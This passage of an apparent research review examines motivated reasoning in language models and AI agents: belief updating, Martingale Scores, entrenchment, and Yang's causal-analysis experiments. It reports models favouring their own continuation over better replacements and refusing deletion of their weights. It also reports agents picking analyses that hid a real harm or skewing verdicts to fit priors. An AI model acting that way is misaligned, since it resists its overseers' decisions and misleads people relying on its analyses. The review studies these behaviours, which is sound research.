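The other objectives So tested make the results harder to interpret. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to maximise profit raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 8.3 percentage points. An instruction to use "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2 points, and one to use "reasonable diligence" raised it by 6.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither phrase gives a model much reason to favour the conclusion that a factory is safe. Perhaps any mention of business makes some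 models more likely to dismiss risk. The effect varied widely, exceeding 15 points in o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini but staying close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model.

Another experiment made the model's own future the stake. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of an AI system in use and its proposed replacement. The replacement was always slightly better on average. The prompt told the model in one run that it was the system in use, and in another that it was the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model chose to keep the old system when told it was that system, but chose to replace it when told it was the replacement.

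The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that answered at random would do this a quarter of the time, but it would argue against its own role just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that this almost never happened. The rates were highest when the two systems had similar scores. In those cases, models in the first role raised switching costs that the prompt had not mentioned, and in the second role they dismissed the same costs.

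The evidence was identical in both roles, so the role must have changed the decision. This does not show that the models wanted to survive. A model told that it is a candidate may argue for itself because that is what candidates do, as a lawyer argues for a client. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures choices, not the motives behind them. A low rate can also mislead, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores when it judged real systems under its own name.

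The studies by So and by Migliarini and colleagues measured models' judgements only after the models had read all the evidence. They did not ask for a probability before and after each piece, so their results cannot show whether a stake made the models give less weight to unwelcome facts, give more weight to welcome ones, or only change their recommendations. The effect of stakes has no consistent direction in other work. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models that divided resources while playing one of the recipients sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave their share to others.

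### News about the model itself

People most reliably learn more from good news than from bad when the news is about themselves, so a model's own ability is a natural thing to test. Models sometimes describe themselves favourably. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with their predictions for AI agents in general. The models predicted that they would behave harmfully less often on six tests and score higher on a test of capability. These are again forecasts made without new evidence, so they don't show how models update.

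In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each model a series of nine programming jobs, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined the job. If it accepted, they told it whether it had succeeded. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. All of the models stayed overconfident, although some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, became less so and declined more jobs.

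A model that started out too confident and under-reacted equally to successes and failures would stay overconfident after many failures, so lasting overconfidence does not show that a model resists bad news in particular. Barkan and colleagues do not report separate weights for successes and failures. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does not either. It had 18 models judge their own accuracy in different school and university subjects from simulated users' unreliable feedback. Before seeing any feedback, 11 of the 18 underestimated their accuracy, so not all models start out overconfident.

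One study did measure responses to good and bad news separately, and it found the opposite of a good-news bias. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model answered a question and then received advice that agreed or disagreed with its answer. When the model could not see its first answer, disagreement changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, and agreement 1.095 times as much. If the model preferred to have been right, it gave too much weight to unwelcome news. But it may have had no such preference, and may just have learned to give way when someone disagrees.

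### What can a model gain or lose?

A model cannot spend a dollar that exists only as text in a prompt, and winning or losing it usually changes nothing about the model. Such a payment can still matter if training has taught the model to pursue whatever score or sum a prompt describes. Being replaced is a different kind of stake, but whether it matters to the model depends on what the model treats as itself. That could be its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one running copy, or the whole family of models it belongs to.

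*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows that training can change this. The researchers trained versions of five models on statements about what the models were, without including any preferences or actions. Versions trained to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to refuse an operation that would delete those weights. Versions trained to identify with a single running copy were 52 points more likely to refuse to end that copy. These versions did not become more protective in general, and often accepted changes to other things more readily. Migliarini and colleagues found something similar using only a prompt. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old model (the same model with further training) reduced the rate of self-serving reversals from 76.6% to 67.9% in one Qwen model and from 33.2% to 16.7%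 in another.

An experimenter should therefore check that a stake affects a model's choices before testing whether it affects the model's beliefs. For example, she could test whether the model will accept a longer task to avoid being replaced. If it won't, symmetric updating about its replacement is weak evidence about motivated reasoning. If it will, she could give it hints of known reliability about its test score and, as in the fertiliser test, toss a coin to decide whether a high or a low score leads to replacement.

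## Do models defend whatever they already believe?

Language models often keep an answer they have already given when new evidence counts against it. In a set of simulated laboratory experiments, however, they gave new data too much weight. Neither habit shows motivated reasoning, because a reasoner can hold an unwelcome belief as firmly as a welcome one.

### Why a Bayesian's next update has no expected direction

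Recall the invented test-taker who starts at 80% and moves to 88.9% after a favourable hint or 66.7% after an unfavourable one. Before the hint arrives, she should give a favourable one a probability of 60%. Her belief will therefore probably rise, but the possible fall is larger, and the average of the two outcomes is exactly 80%. If she expected to end up higher on average, she would have reason to raise her belief now, before hearing the hint. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

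expected posterior, given the prior = prior

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to look for entrenchment without needing to know the right answers. They collected many updates and fitted a straight line:

posterior − prior = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance of the updates and the priors divided by the variance of the priors. For a Bayesian, it should be close to zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues read as entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1 and beliefs of 50% don't change on average, beliefs of 90% will rise to an average of 94% and beliefs of 10% will fall to an average of 6%.

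They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, all now several generations old. The questions came from forecasting sites, r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions) and a machine learning conference, for which the models decided whether to accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Their prompts included an instruction to question their beliefs, an instruction to argue only for them, or neither. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step.

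With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Telling models to question their beliefs made little difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

The three negative scores raise some doubt about the measure, because all of them came from paper review under the prompt to argue only for one's existing belief, where entrenchment should have been strongest. Perhaps the first probabilities were already so extreme that they had little room to become more extreme. The score may also partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to one-sided reasoning, since GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer.

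### A cautious reasoner can look entrenched

A Bayesian's expected update is zero according to her own probabilities, but a researcher averages the updates that actually happened. The two averages agree only if the Bayesian is calibrated, meaning that the claims she rates at 60% are true 60% of the time.

Suppose a cautious man gives a probability of 60% to each claim in a group of which 80% are true, and 40% to each claim in a group of which 20% are true. A source that is right two times in three then reports on each claim, and he follows Bayes' rule exactly. His belief of 60% rises to 75% if the source supports the claim and falls to 42.9% if the source denies it. Since 80% of the claims in this group are true, 60% of the reports support them, and his average belief rises to 62.1%. By the same reasoning, his beliefs of 40% fall to an average of 37.9%. The man's Martingale Score is 0.21,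 higher than any that He and colleagues found for step-by-step reasoning, although his response weight is 1 for every piece of evidence.

He and colleagues do offer evidence that the score measures a fault. They compared it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25. In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had higher (worse) Brier scores. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above 0.25. If positive Martingale Scores came only from cautious models moving towards the truth, there would be no obvious reason for those models to forecast worse.

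But He and colleagues also found that updates brought beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, as one would expect from a cautious reasoner. They compared Brier scores across different models and prompts, so the comparison does not show that entrenchment caused the errors. They could not establish the link for paper review. ChangeMyView had the highest average score, but that score is the hardest to interpret because there are no outcomes to check calibration against.

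### Noise in the stated belief

Errors in measuring the prior distort the score in the other direction. If a model's real belief is 50% but it happens to report 55%, its next report will probably be lower, and it will seem to have retreated from its prior. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this effect for errors that are independent from one report to the next:

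measured slope = (covariance of real updates and real priors − noise variance) / (variance of real priors + noise variance)

For a Bayesian, the covariance between true priors and updates is zero, so noise in the measured priors makes the measured slope negative. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a perfect Bayesian will score −0.2 and appear to over-react to evidence.

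The correction uses a third report, taken one step earlier:

corrected slope = covariance of (next belief − current belief) and previous belief / covariance of current belief and previous belief

The error in the previous report is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so it averages out. Akke and colleagues checked this on a simulated Bayesian with noisy reports. The original formula gave −0.035, and the corrected one gave 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

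Independent noise would therefore hide entrenchment, so it cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. But the errors in their probabilities were probably not independent, because GPT-4o estimated all the probabilities for a chain of reasoning in one reply. A constant error would cancel out of the updates and only pull the score towards zero. But if a one-sided argument pushed GPT-4o's estimates further and further from the model's real belief, the growing error could produce a positive score.

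Akke and colleagues applied the correction to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, each model chose a batch of experiments to find, for example, the best protein variant or reaction conditions, then saw the results. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model thought each option was to be part of the best combination. The corrected slopes were negative at every step, so the models over-reacted to new data. Their beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones. The pattern remained when the prompt disguised the chemical options as things like cars and trees, which left the model with no useful prior knowledge for the task.

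Poor calibration could also contribute to this result. An overconfident reasoner who updates correctly still moves back towards the middle when good evidence arrives. Akke and colleagues report clear overconfidence in the stated beliefs, though they could not tell whether it came from the models or from the judge.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differed. In He and colleagues' study, the models mostly worked with information they already had, while in Akke and colleagues' study they received new results in every round. Neither study examines whether an agent protects its prior by choosing analyses that fit it.

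### Keeping an answer after the facts change

Models sometimes keep an answer despite new information. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models general rules about invented things, then revealed further facts one at a time. For example, a model might read that a Kitylu is a kind of tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. Asked whether the Kitylu is made of titanium, it should say yes, then change its answer to no if it learns that the Kitylu is an exception.

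Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where a model had just answered "yes". They measured how often its next answer was correct after a supporting fact, and subtracted how often it was correct after a fact that defeated the conclusion. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, on two types of reasoning. One type used chains of general rules and the other used categories that inherit properties from broader ones. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model setup and reasoning type they could test, which they describe as near-universal confirmation bias.

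The gaps in accuracy varied widely. With chains of rules, GPT-5.1 was correct 97.0% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% after defeating ones. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 99.4% and 90.7%. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67.0 points without extended thinking and only 0.8 points with it, though the smaller gap was still one of the 17 significant results. Thinking does not reliably remove the gap, however, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a gap of 66.8 points on the same task.

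This measure compares turns where the model should keep its answer with turns where it should change it, and several habits besides entrenchment could produce a gap. A model that always said "yes" would be right after nearly every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. So would a model that repeated its last answer. General under-reaction to new facts would also produce a gap, because a model that already says "yes" gives the same answer even if it underweights a supporting fact. Testing turns where the model has said "no" and a new fact restores the conclusion would distinguish always saying "yes" from repeating the last answer, but Sadhu and colleagues left such turns out of their analysis. Asking for probabilities instead of "yes" or "no" would help to identify under-reaction.

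Some models kept the old answer even though they recognised what the new fact meant. In the tests with chains of rules, Sadhu and colleagues also asked models whether each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakening" for 95.4% of the defeating facts but revised its conclusion correctly after only 20.3% of them. This looks more like a failure to apply the evidence than a judgement that the evidence was weak.

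The order of the two questions matters, though. When Sadhu and colleagues asked six other configurations about the effect first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on that question fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The gap between supporting and defeating facts stayed about the same or grew in all six. In one Gemma model it rose from roughly zero to 25.9 points, so the lack of a gap in the original order did not prove that the model was unbiased.

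### Moral judgments and planted answers

Wang and Koch (2026) report a different kind of asymmetry in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and measured the probability of each answer. They then reminded the model of its first answer and presented an argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale.

In every model, the old answer lost more probability than the advocated answer gained. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average loss was 33.5 points and the average gain was 8.9. This gap isn't necessarily a sign of resistance, because a model that moves partway toward the advocated answer can also show it. If a model starts at 2, reads an argument for 6 and settles on 4, its old answer loses probability and the advocated answer gains none.

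Wang and Koch also compared how models responded to near and distant positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average answer moved 46% of the way towards the advocated position when it was at most two steps away, but only 12% when it was four or more steps away. Five of the eight models showed a significant drop, while DeepSeek-V3.2 moved further towards distant positions than near ones. A drop isn't necessarily a bias, because it can be reasonable to trust a source less when its claim seems implausible. Moral dilemmas also have no likelihood ratios, so nobody can say how far a model should have moved.

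The main analysis compares opposing arguments only with one another, so it measures how models' resistance grows with an argument's distance from their own position. It does not test whether models give more weight to arguments on their own side.

In a second experiment, Wang and Koch planted an answer that the model had not preferred. GPT-4o switched to the planted answer in 91% of trials when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was presented as the user's, and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 13%, 11% and 8%. Where a model had switched, Wang and Koch then gave it an argument for its original answer. Seven models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of these cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%.

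Wang and Koch interpret this as commitment. But they presented each counterargument in a new conversation that repeated the sentence planting the answer, so the model may have been responding to the same suggestion again rather than defending a position it had adopted.

Models came closest to entrenchment when they discussed a dilemma with three copies of themselves that had been assigned positions. The probability of GPT-4o's first answer rose by 13 points when all three copies supported it, but by 27 points when one supported it and two opposed it. General under-reaction cannot explain why mostly contrary arguments made the model more confident. Weak opposing arguments might explain it, since a reader can reasonably become surer of a view after seeing a poor case against it.

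### Separating entrenchment from a wish

Wishful thinking may not affect the Martingale Score. Suppose a reasoner hopes that the answer to every question is yes, and raises its probability by five points whatever its prior. The fitted line will have a constant of five points and a slope of zero, so the reasoner will get the same score as a Bayesian despite its bias towards "yes".

Models can also become entrenched in a belief without preferring a particular answer. The models in the study by Sadhu and colleagues had no evident reason to prefer that a Kitylu be made of titanium. A model might also defend a conclusion that is bad news for the client it is helping, much as a hypochondriac dismisses a clear scan.

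One could reply that models wish to have been right, which would make every belief they have stated welcome. GPT-4o's preference for answers labelled as its own fits this idea, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that the model treats its earlier answer as the result of careful thought and therefore as evidence. Experiments can separate a wish about the world from the prior by varying which one the evidence supports, but they can't do this for a wish to have been right, because that wish always favours the prior.

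The experiment has to vary independently whether the evidence is welcome and whether it agrees with the prior. In an invented example, a ship carries either wheat or barley, and the chance of wheat, based on past records, is 80% for some ships and 20% for others. A coin toss decides whether the model's client will profit from wheat or from barley. An inspector who is right three times in four then reports wheat or barley. This gives eight combinations, two for each cell of the table below, which shows the response weights of an invented model.

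| | Agrees with the prior | Contradicts the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Unwelcome | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Comparing the rows shows that the wish adds 0.2 to the response weight, and comparing the columns shows that entrenchment adds 0.4. An experimenter who tested the model only when it already expected the profitable cargo would compare 1.1 with 0.5 and might attribute the whole difference of 0.6 to a wish. If she tested it only when it expected the unprofitable cargo, she would compare 0.7 with 0.9 and conclude that the model was pessimistic.

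Rounding distorts the estimate of entrenchment more than the estimate of the wish. Evidence that agrees with a prior always pushes the answer towards the nearer end of the scale, where rounding matters more. A Bayesian who started at 80% and rounded to the nearest 5% would have response weights of 0.74 for a report that agrees with her prior and 1.08 for one that contradicts it. Rounding would therefore hide some entrenchment, but it would affect welcome and unwelcome reports equally, since both rows contain the same priors and the same reports.

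The experimenter should ask about wheat in half the runs and barley in the other half, so that a habit of saying "yes" cancels out. She should also include runs in which the inspector never boarded the ship and only guessed. If the model still moves from 80% towards 100% in those runs, its own reasoning is strengthening the belief without any evidence. He and colleagues were looking for this kind of entrenchment, which a response weight cannot measure because the required shift is zero.

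## Do AI agents search harder when a result contradicts them?

Some agents do, at least in one medical task. When a correct analysis suggested that a vaccine causes cancer, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about four times as many further commands as it did when the same numbers seemed to be about alcohol. In two thirds of the vaccine runs, it ended up preferring an analysis that hid the harm. This could be motivated reasoning, but a careful analyst also has reason to check a surprising result.

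People also tend to search longer when the results so far are unwelcome. *When to Stop Information Search?* (Decision Science News) describes an experiment by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, in which subjects put saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it would turn green. Some believed that green meant they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those who hoped for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) found that people who could gain by acting selfishly were more likely to keep gathering information when what they had seen so far suggested that selfishness would harm others than when it suggested no harm.

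Uneven searching need not bias the conclusion. A Bayesian can stop searching whenever she likes and her expected update is still zero, as long as she takes account of everything she finds. The conclusion becomes biased when someone treats the most agreeable result as the only one. An agent can easily do this by running many analyses and reporting just one.

### Yang's three levels

Yang distinguishes three patterns, each requiring more evidence than the last. A *framing effect* occurs when an agent's conclusion changes because the same numbers are described differently, and an experimenter can show it by comparing the conclusions. A *prior-aligned framing effect* is a shift towards what the agent already believed, so the experimenter also needs a separate measure of the agent's beliefs. *Motivated reasoning*, in Yang's broad sense of handling evidence selectively to favour what the prior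 supports, can lead to the same conclusion as Bayesian updating, so the experimenter has to examine the steps of the analysis.

To measure priors, Yang had each agent compare claims in pairs. In medicine, for instance, the agent had to say which was more likely to increase the risk of pharyngeal (throat) cancer: COVID-19 vaccination, regular alcohol use or an unnamed "exposure X". With three pairs, two orders, nine ways of asking and three phrasings, this made 162 comparisons per subject. Yang then fitted a strength to each claim:

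probability of choosing claim A over claim B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the strengths of the two claims. They don't show how probable an agent considers each claim. An agent that gave the claims probabilities of 2% and 1% might choose the first every time, and so might an agent that gave them 99% and 1%.

Yang then gave the agents invented data with three descriptions. One fit the agents' priors, one contradicted them, and one mentioned nothing they could have a view about.

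| | Medicine | Elections | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | Did fraud shift the margin by more than 0.5 points? | Is the attacker more likely than not to win decisively in 2028? |
| Fits the prior | Alcohol | Venezuela, 2024 | Turkey against Cyprus |
| Neutral | Exposure X | Country X | State A against State B |
| Goes against the prior | COVID-19 vaccine | United States, 2024 | China against Taiwan |
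| True answer in the data | Yes | Yes, about 0.9 points | Yes, 58% |

The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their priors matched the intended order, except that GPT-5.6 Sol considered success least likely for the unnamed State A. Yang made ten datasets for each subject and ran each agent five times on every dataset under every description, 1,800 runs in total. The agents could write code and choose their own methods, and Yang built the data so that different choices would lead to different answers. The geopolitical data, for example, combined 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulations, and each agent had to decide how much weight to give each source.

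In all three subjects, the agents as a group answered "yes" most often when the description matched their priors and least often when it contradicted them. The gaps were generally larger where the pairwise comparisons had shown a stronger preference. In medicine, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "yes" 84 percentage points more often for alcohol than for the vaccine. The gap was 70 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers hardly changed in medicine or geopolitics but followed its priors in the election task. These results are good evidence for the first two patterns. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, and it comes mainly from the medical task.

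### Why adjusting for later events is a mistake

Each medical dataset described 20,000 invented patients. The agent had to report an odds ratio, which is the odds of cancer among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people, so 1 means no association. To calculate it, the agent had to choose a specification, meaning a set of variables, a sample and a statistical model. The main decision was which variables to adjust for. Adjusting for age, for example, means comparing exposed and unexposed people of the same age.

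Researchers should usually adjust for factors that came before the exposure and also affect the risk of cancer. Adjusting for something the exposure caused can remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose drinking inflames the throat, and the inflammation both leads to cancer and sends people to the doctor. Drinkers and non-drinkers who saw a doctor equally often would then tend to have similarly inflamed throats, so comparing them would hide some of the harm from drinking.

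Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that the same mistake can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. In their simulation, education lowered women's risk of breast cancer by making them less likely to smoke, but raised it in other ways. Overall, educated women's risk was 2 percentage points higher. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points because it removed the benefit of smoking less.

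Adjusting for a later event can even create an association between an exposure and a disease it doesn't affect. Suppose a harmless exposure makes people see the doctor less often, while early cancer makes them go more often. An exposed person with many visits is then more likely to have cancer than an unexposed person with the same number of visits, so the exposure looks dangerous.

Yang's data included two variables of this kind, the number of doctor's visits and the number of medicines during the follow-up period. In the main datasets, the exposure caused cancer. Adjusting only for earlier characteristics gave the correct odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Adding the later variables lowered the estimate, and in some analyses the exposure then looked harmless or even protective.

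Yang then made ten more datasets in which the exposure had no effect, and ran the agents another 600 times. In these datasets, the correct specification showed no effect, and adding the later variables made the exposure look harmful, so the same mistake favoured the opposite conclusion from before. An agent that protects its beliefs should make this mistake for the vaccine when the harm is real, and for alcohol when there is no harm.

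### What the agents did

The table shows how often each agent preferred a specification that included the later variables.

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One way to summarise these figures is to take the vaccine rate minus the alcohol rate when the harm is real, then subtract the same difference when there is no effect. This cancels out any fixed tendency to treat vaccines differently from alcohol. The result is 60 points for Claude, 20 for Gemini, 52 for GLM and zero for GPT.

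The reversal was incomplete, however. Claude's preference for the later variables disappeared in the data with no effect but did not move to alcohol. Gemini's did move, but its figures represent four of 50 vaccine runs and six of 50 alcohol runs. Only GLM made the mistake often in both kinds of data and in the predicted direction each time. But GLM also preferred the wrong specification in 40% of alcohol runs when the harm was real, where the mistake worked against its prior, so some of its errors must have another cause.

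Yang also counted the commands that each agent ran after it had first fitted the correct specification. These are the averages:

| Agent | Real harm, alcohol | Real harm, vaccine | No effect, alcohol | No effect, vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.08 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.96 | 19.24 | 17.56 | 14.24 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.92 | 4.18 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.18 | 4.80 | 5.14 |

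When the harm was real, all four agents ran more commands for the vaccine than for alcohol, though GPT's difference was tiny. When there was no effect, the three agents other than GPT ran more for alcohol, but Claude's difference was only 0.13 commands. The counts are a rough measure of effort, because one command can fit a single model or twenty. Since the count begins when the agent first fits the correct specification, an agent that happens to try it early will seem to search longer.

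The pattern is clearer in the last specification each agent fitted. When the harm was real, GLM's last specification included the later variables in 4% of alcohol runs and 52% of vaccine runs. When there was no effect, the figures were 22% and 4%. Claude and Gemini showed smaller reversals. GPT's differences were small and ran the opposite way, with 8% of alcohol runs and 2% of vaccine runs when the harm was real, and 2% and 12% when there was no effect.

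Claude and GLM tried the later variables more often for the vaccine in both kinds of data, so the label itself may have suggested them. The main thing that changed with the results was how often these agents kept the later variables after seeing what happened to the estimate.

Yang leaves the neutral exposure out of these comparisons, so it is unclear whether the vaccine label made the agents more likely to choose the wrong specification or the alcohol label made them less likely to.

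### Could a rational analyst do the same?

Many philosophers and psychologists see nothing irrational in checking unexpected results more closely. The philosopher Kevin Dorst defends the practice in *Rational polarization* (2023). Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, compares it to science, where researchers put more effort into explaining anomalies than results that their theory predicts.

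Kelly also imagines Socrates arguing for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who does not believe in it. If Cebes rejects the argument simply because he thinks its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him study the argument more closely and he finds a real flaw, he is right to reject it, even if he would have missed the same flaw in an argument he agreed with.

By this standard, the agents were not at fault for running extra commands in the vaccine runs. But the correct specification had no flaw that justified replacing it with one that included the later variables. When an agent made that change, its extra checking led it from a right answer to a wrong one. Kelly adds that people who know they examine evidence unevenly should become less confident in the beliefs this has favoured, because they have probably found more flaws in the evidence against those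 beliefs than in the evidence for them.

The reversed data are good evidence that Claude was not simply applying a different method to vaccines than to alcohol. In the vaccine runs, it adjusted for the later variables 66% of the time when this hid a harm, and never when it would have created one. There could seem to be a good reason to adjust for doctor visits in a vaccine study, since people who see doctors often may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to have a cancer found. But an agent with a fixed view about how to study vaccines would apply it whatever the estimate was.

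But the reversal does not rule out an analyst who is unsure which specification is right and uses the results to decide. Suppose she initially gives the correct specification a 70% chance of being right and the one with the later variables a 30% chance. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that the vaccine causes cancer and a 95% chance that alcohol does. One specification shows harm and the other does not, and she assumes that the right one shows the truth and that either would be equally likely to mislead her if it were wrong. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the correct specification is right:

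| | Alcohol | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is real | 98% | 11% |
| There is no effect | 11% | 98% |

She would reverse more completely than any of Yang's agents, without wanting either answer to be true. She reasons like the woman who was 90% sure of a claim and had good reason to doubt a stranger who denied it.

This defence works only if the analyst is unsure about the specification. If she had been 99.9% sure of the correct one, she would still be 98% sure after seeing that it made the vaccine look harmful. The agents' data dictionary showed that both variables came from the follow-up period, so a competent analyst had good reason to suspect them. An experimenter could measure an agent's uncertainty by asking it to choose a specification and say how sure it is before it sees any estimates. If it is nearly certain of the correct one and abandons it after an unexpected result, the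 Bayesian defence fails.

Even then, the agent might only be entrenched, since nothing in the experiment gives it a reason to *want* alcohol to cause cancer.

### The same analysis with a different verdict

Much of the labels' effect did not depend on the choice of specification. When the harm was real, Gemini answered "yes" 70 points more often for alcohol than for the vaccine, so it answered "yes" in at most 30% of vaccine runs. It made the mistake of preferring the later variables in only 8% of vaccine runs, so in at least 62% it avoided that mistake and still concluded that the vaccine was harmless.

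Claude showed a similar pattern when there was no effect. It never preferred the later variables, and its average odds ratios were nearly identical under all three labels. Yet it concluded that the exposure causes cancer in 24% of the alcohol runs, 12% of the exposure X runs, and none of the vaccine runs. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which the verdicts of an agent told to seek confirmation shifted more than its estimates.

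A Bayesian could reach different verdicts from the same estimate. Yang's prompt asked for the agent's "best causal interpretation", and alcohol does cause throat cancer, so one dataset without an effect should not persuade an epidemiologist otherwise. But Yang points out that people often give an agent data to learn what the data show. If the agent's verdict depends partly on beliefs those people did not supply, they may count the same background knowledge twice, once in its verdict and once in their own judgement.

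### What clearer instructions did

Yang also used the data with a real harm to test whether better instructions would reduce the effect, and reports the results for GLM-5.2. One version of the prompt added a sentence stating that the aim was to estimate the total causal effect of the exposure. Another also made it clearer that the doctor's visits and medicines came after the exposure.

| Instructions | "Yes" for alcohol | "Yes" for vaccine | Gap in conclusions | Gap in odds ratios |
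|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 12% | 88 points | about 0.41 |
| Aim stated | 100% | 28% | 72 points | about 0.33 |
| Aim and timing stated | 100% | 46% | 54 points | about 0.15 |

The instructions helped, but that doesn't show why the agent went wrong. They would help an analyst who was honestly unsure about the specification by removing some of the doubt. They would also help a motivated reasoner, since on Kunda's account people give up a conclusion they want when they can no longer build a respectable case for it.

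With the clearer prompt, the gap in odds ratios fell by almost two thirds, while the gap in conclusions fell by less than two fifths, so the prompt seems to have corrected GLM's analysis more than its verdicts. The alcohol figure was already at 100%, so better instructions could only narrow the gap. It would be useful to repeat the test on data with no effect, where GLM wrongly blamed alcohol in 74% of runs under the original prompt. Clearer instructions might lower that rate.

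### How steady is the steadiest agent?

GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost none of the pattern in the medical task. Yang read its reasoning and found that it often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the results agreed with its prior. When there was no effect, it still concluded in 26% of runs that the vaccine causes cancer, in 40% that exposure X does, and in 32% that alcohol does. These error rates do not follow the order of its priors.

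The same model relied more on prior knowledge in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026). Zhang and Li gave agents 18 biology questions about gene activity in single cells, then altered the data to point to a different answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the new answer in 65% of runs. On ten questions about particular genes, Claude agents followed the altered data in 58% of runs, and in 93% when meaningless codes replaced the gene names. The GPT agents also followed the data more often with the codes. So the agents could analyse the data but often kept to what they already knew. Distrusting data that contradict established biology can be reasonable, but in most runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

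A more direct way to find out whether results drive an agent's choice of analysis is to run the agent again on slightly different data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, do this with random subsamples of the original dataset. They calculate a ratio:

selection multiplier = how often the agent picks the analysis when its result looks favourable / how often it picks the analysis overall

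A multiplier of 1 means the result doesn't affect the choice. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol had a multiplier of nearly 2, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still had a multiplier of 2.42.

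These figures do not show that agents protect their beliefs, because "favourable" here means statistically significant and the minimum-wage prompt asked for striking results. But the method would suit Yang's question. An experimenter could rerun an agent on many subsamples of one medical dataset, first under the alcohol label and then under the vaccine label, and count estimates of harm as favourable. If the agent picks its analyses to fit its prior, the multiplier should be above 1 for alcohol and below 1 for the vaccine. As with the reversed data, an analyst who is unsure of the specification could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter would need to ask the agent for its preferred specification in advance.

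## Do assigned personas and political identities change how models weigh evidence?

Assigned personas can change what an AI agent reports from a dataset. In one experiment, agents with opposing views on immigration tended to draw opposite conclusions from the same survey, and most of their analyses passed review. But a persona changes a model's prior beliefs as well as its preferences, so different conclusions do not show that the model weighs welcome and unwelcome evidence unequally. A limited search found no experiment that measured the probabilities a model assigned under a persona before and after it saw matched welcome and unwelcome evidence.

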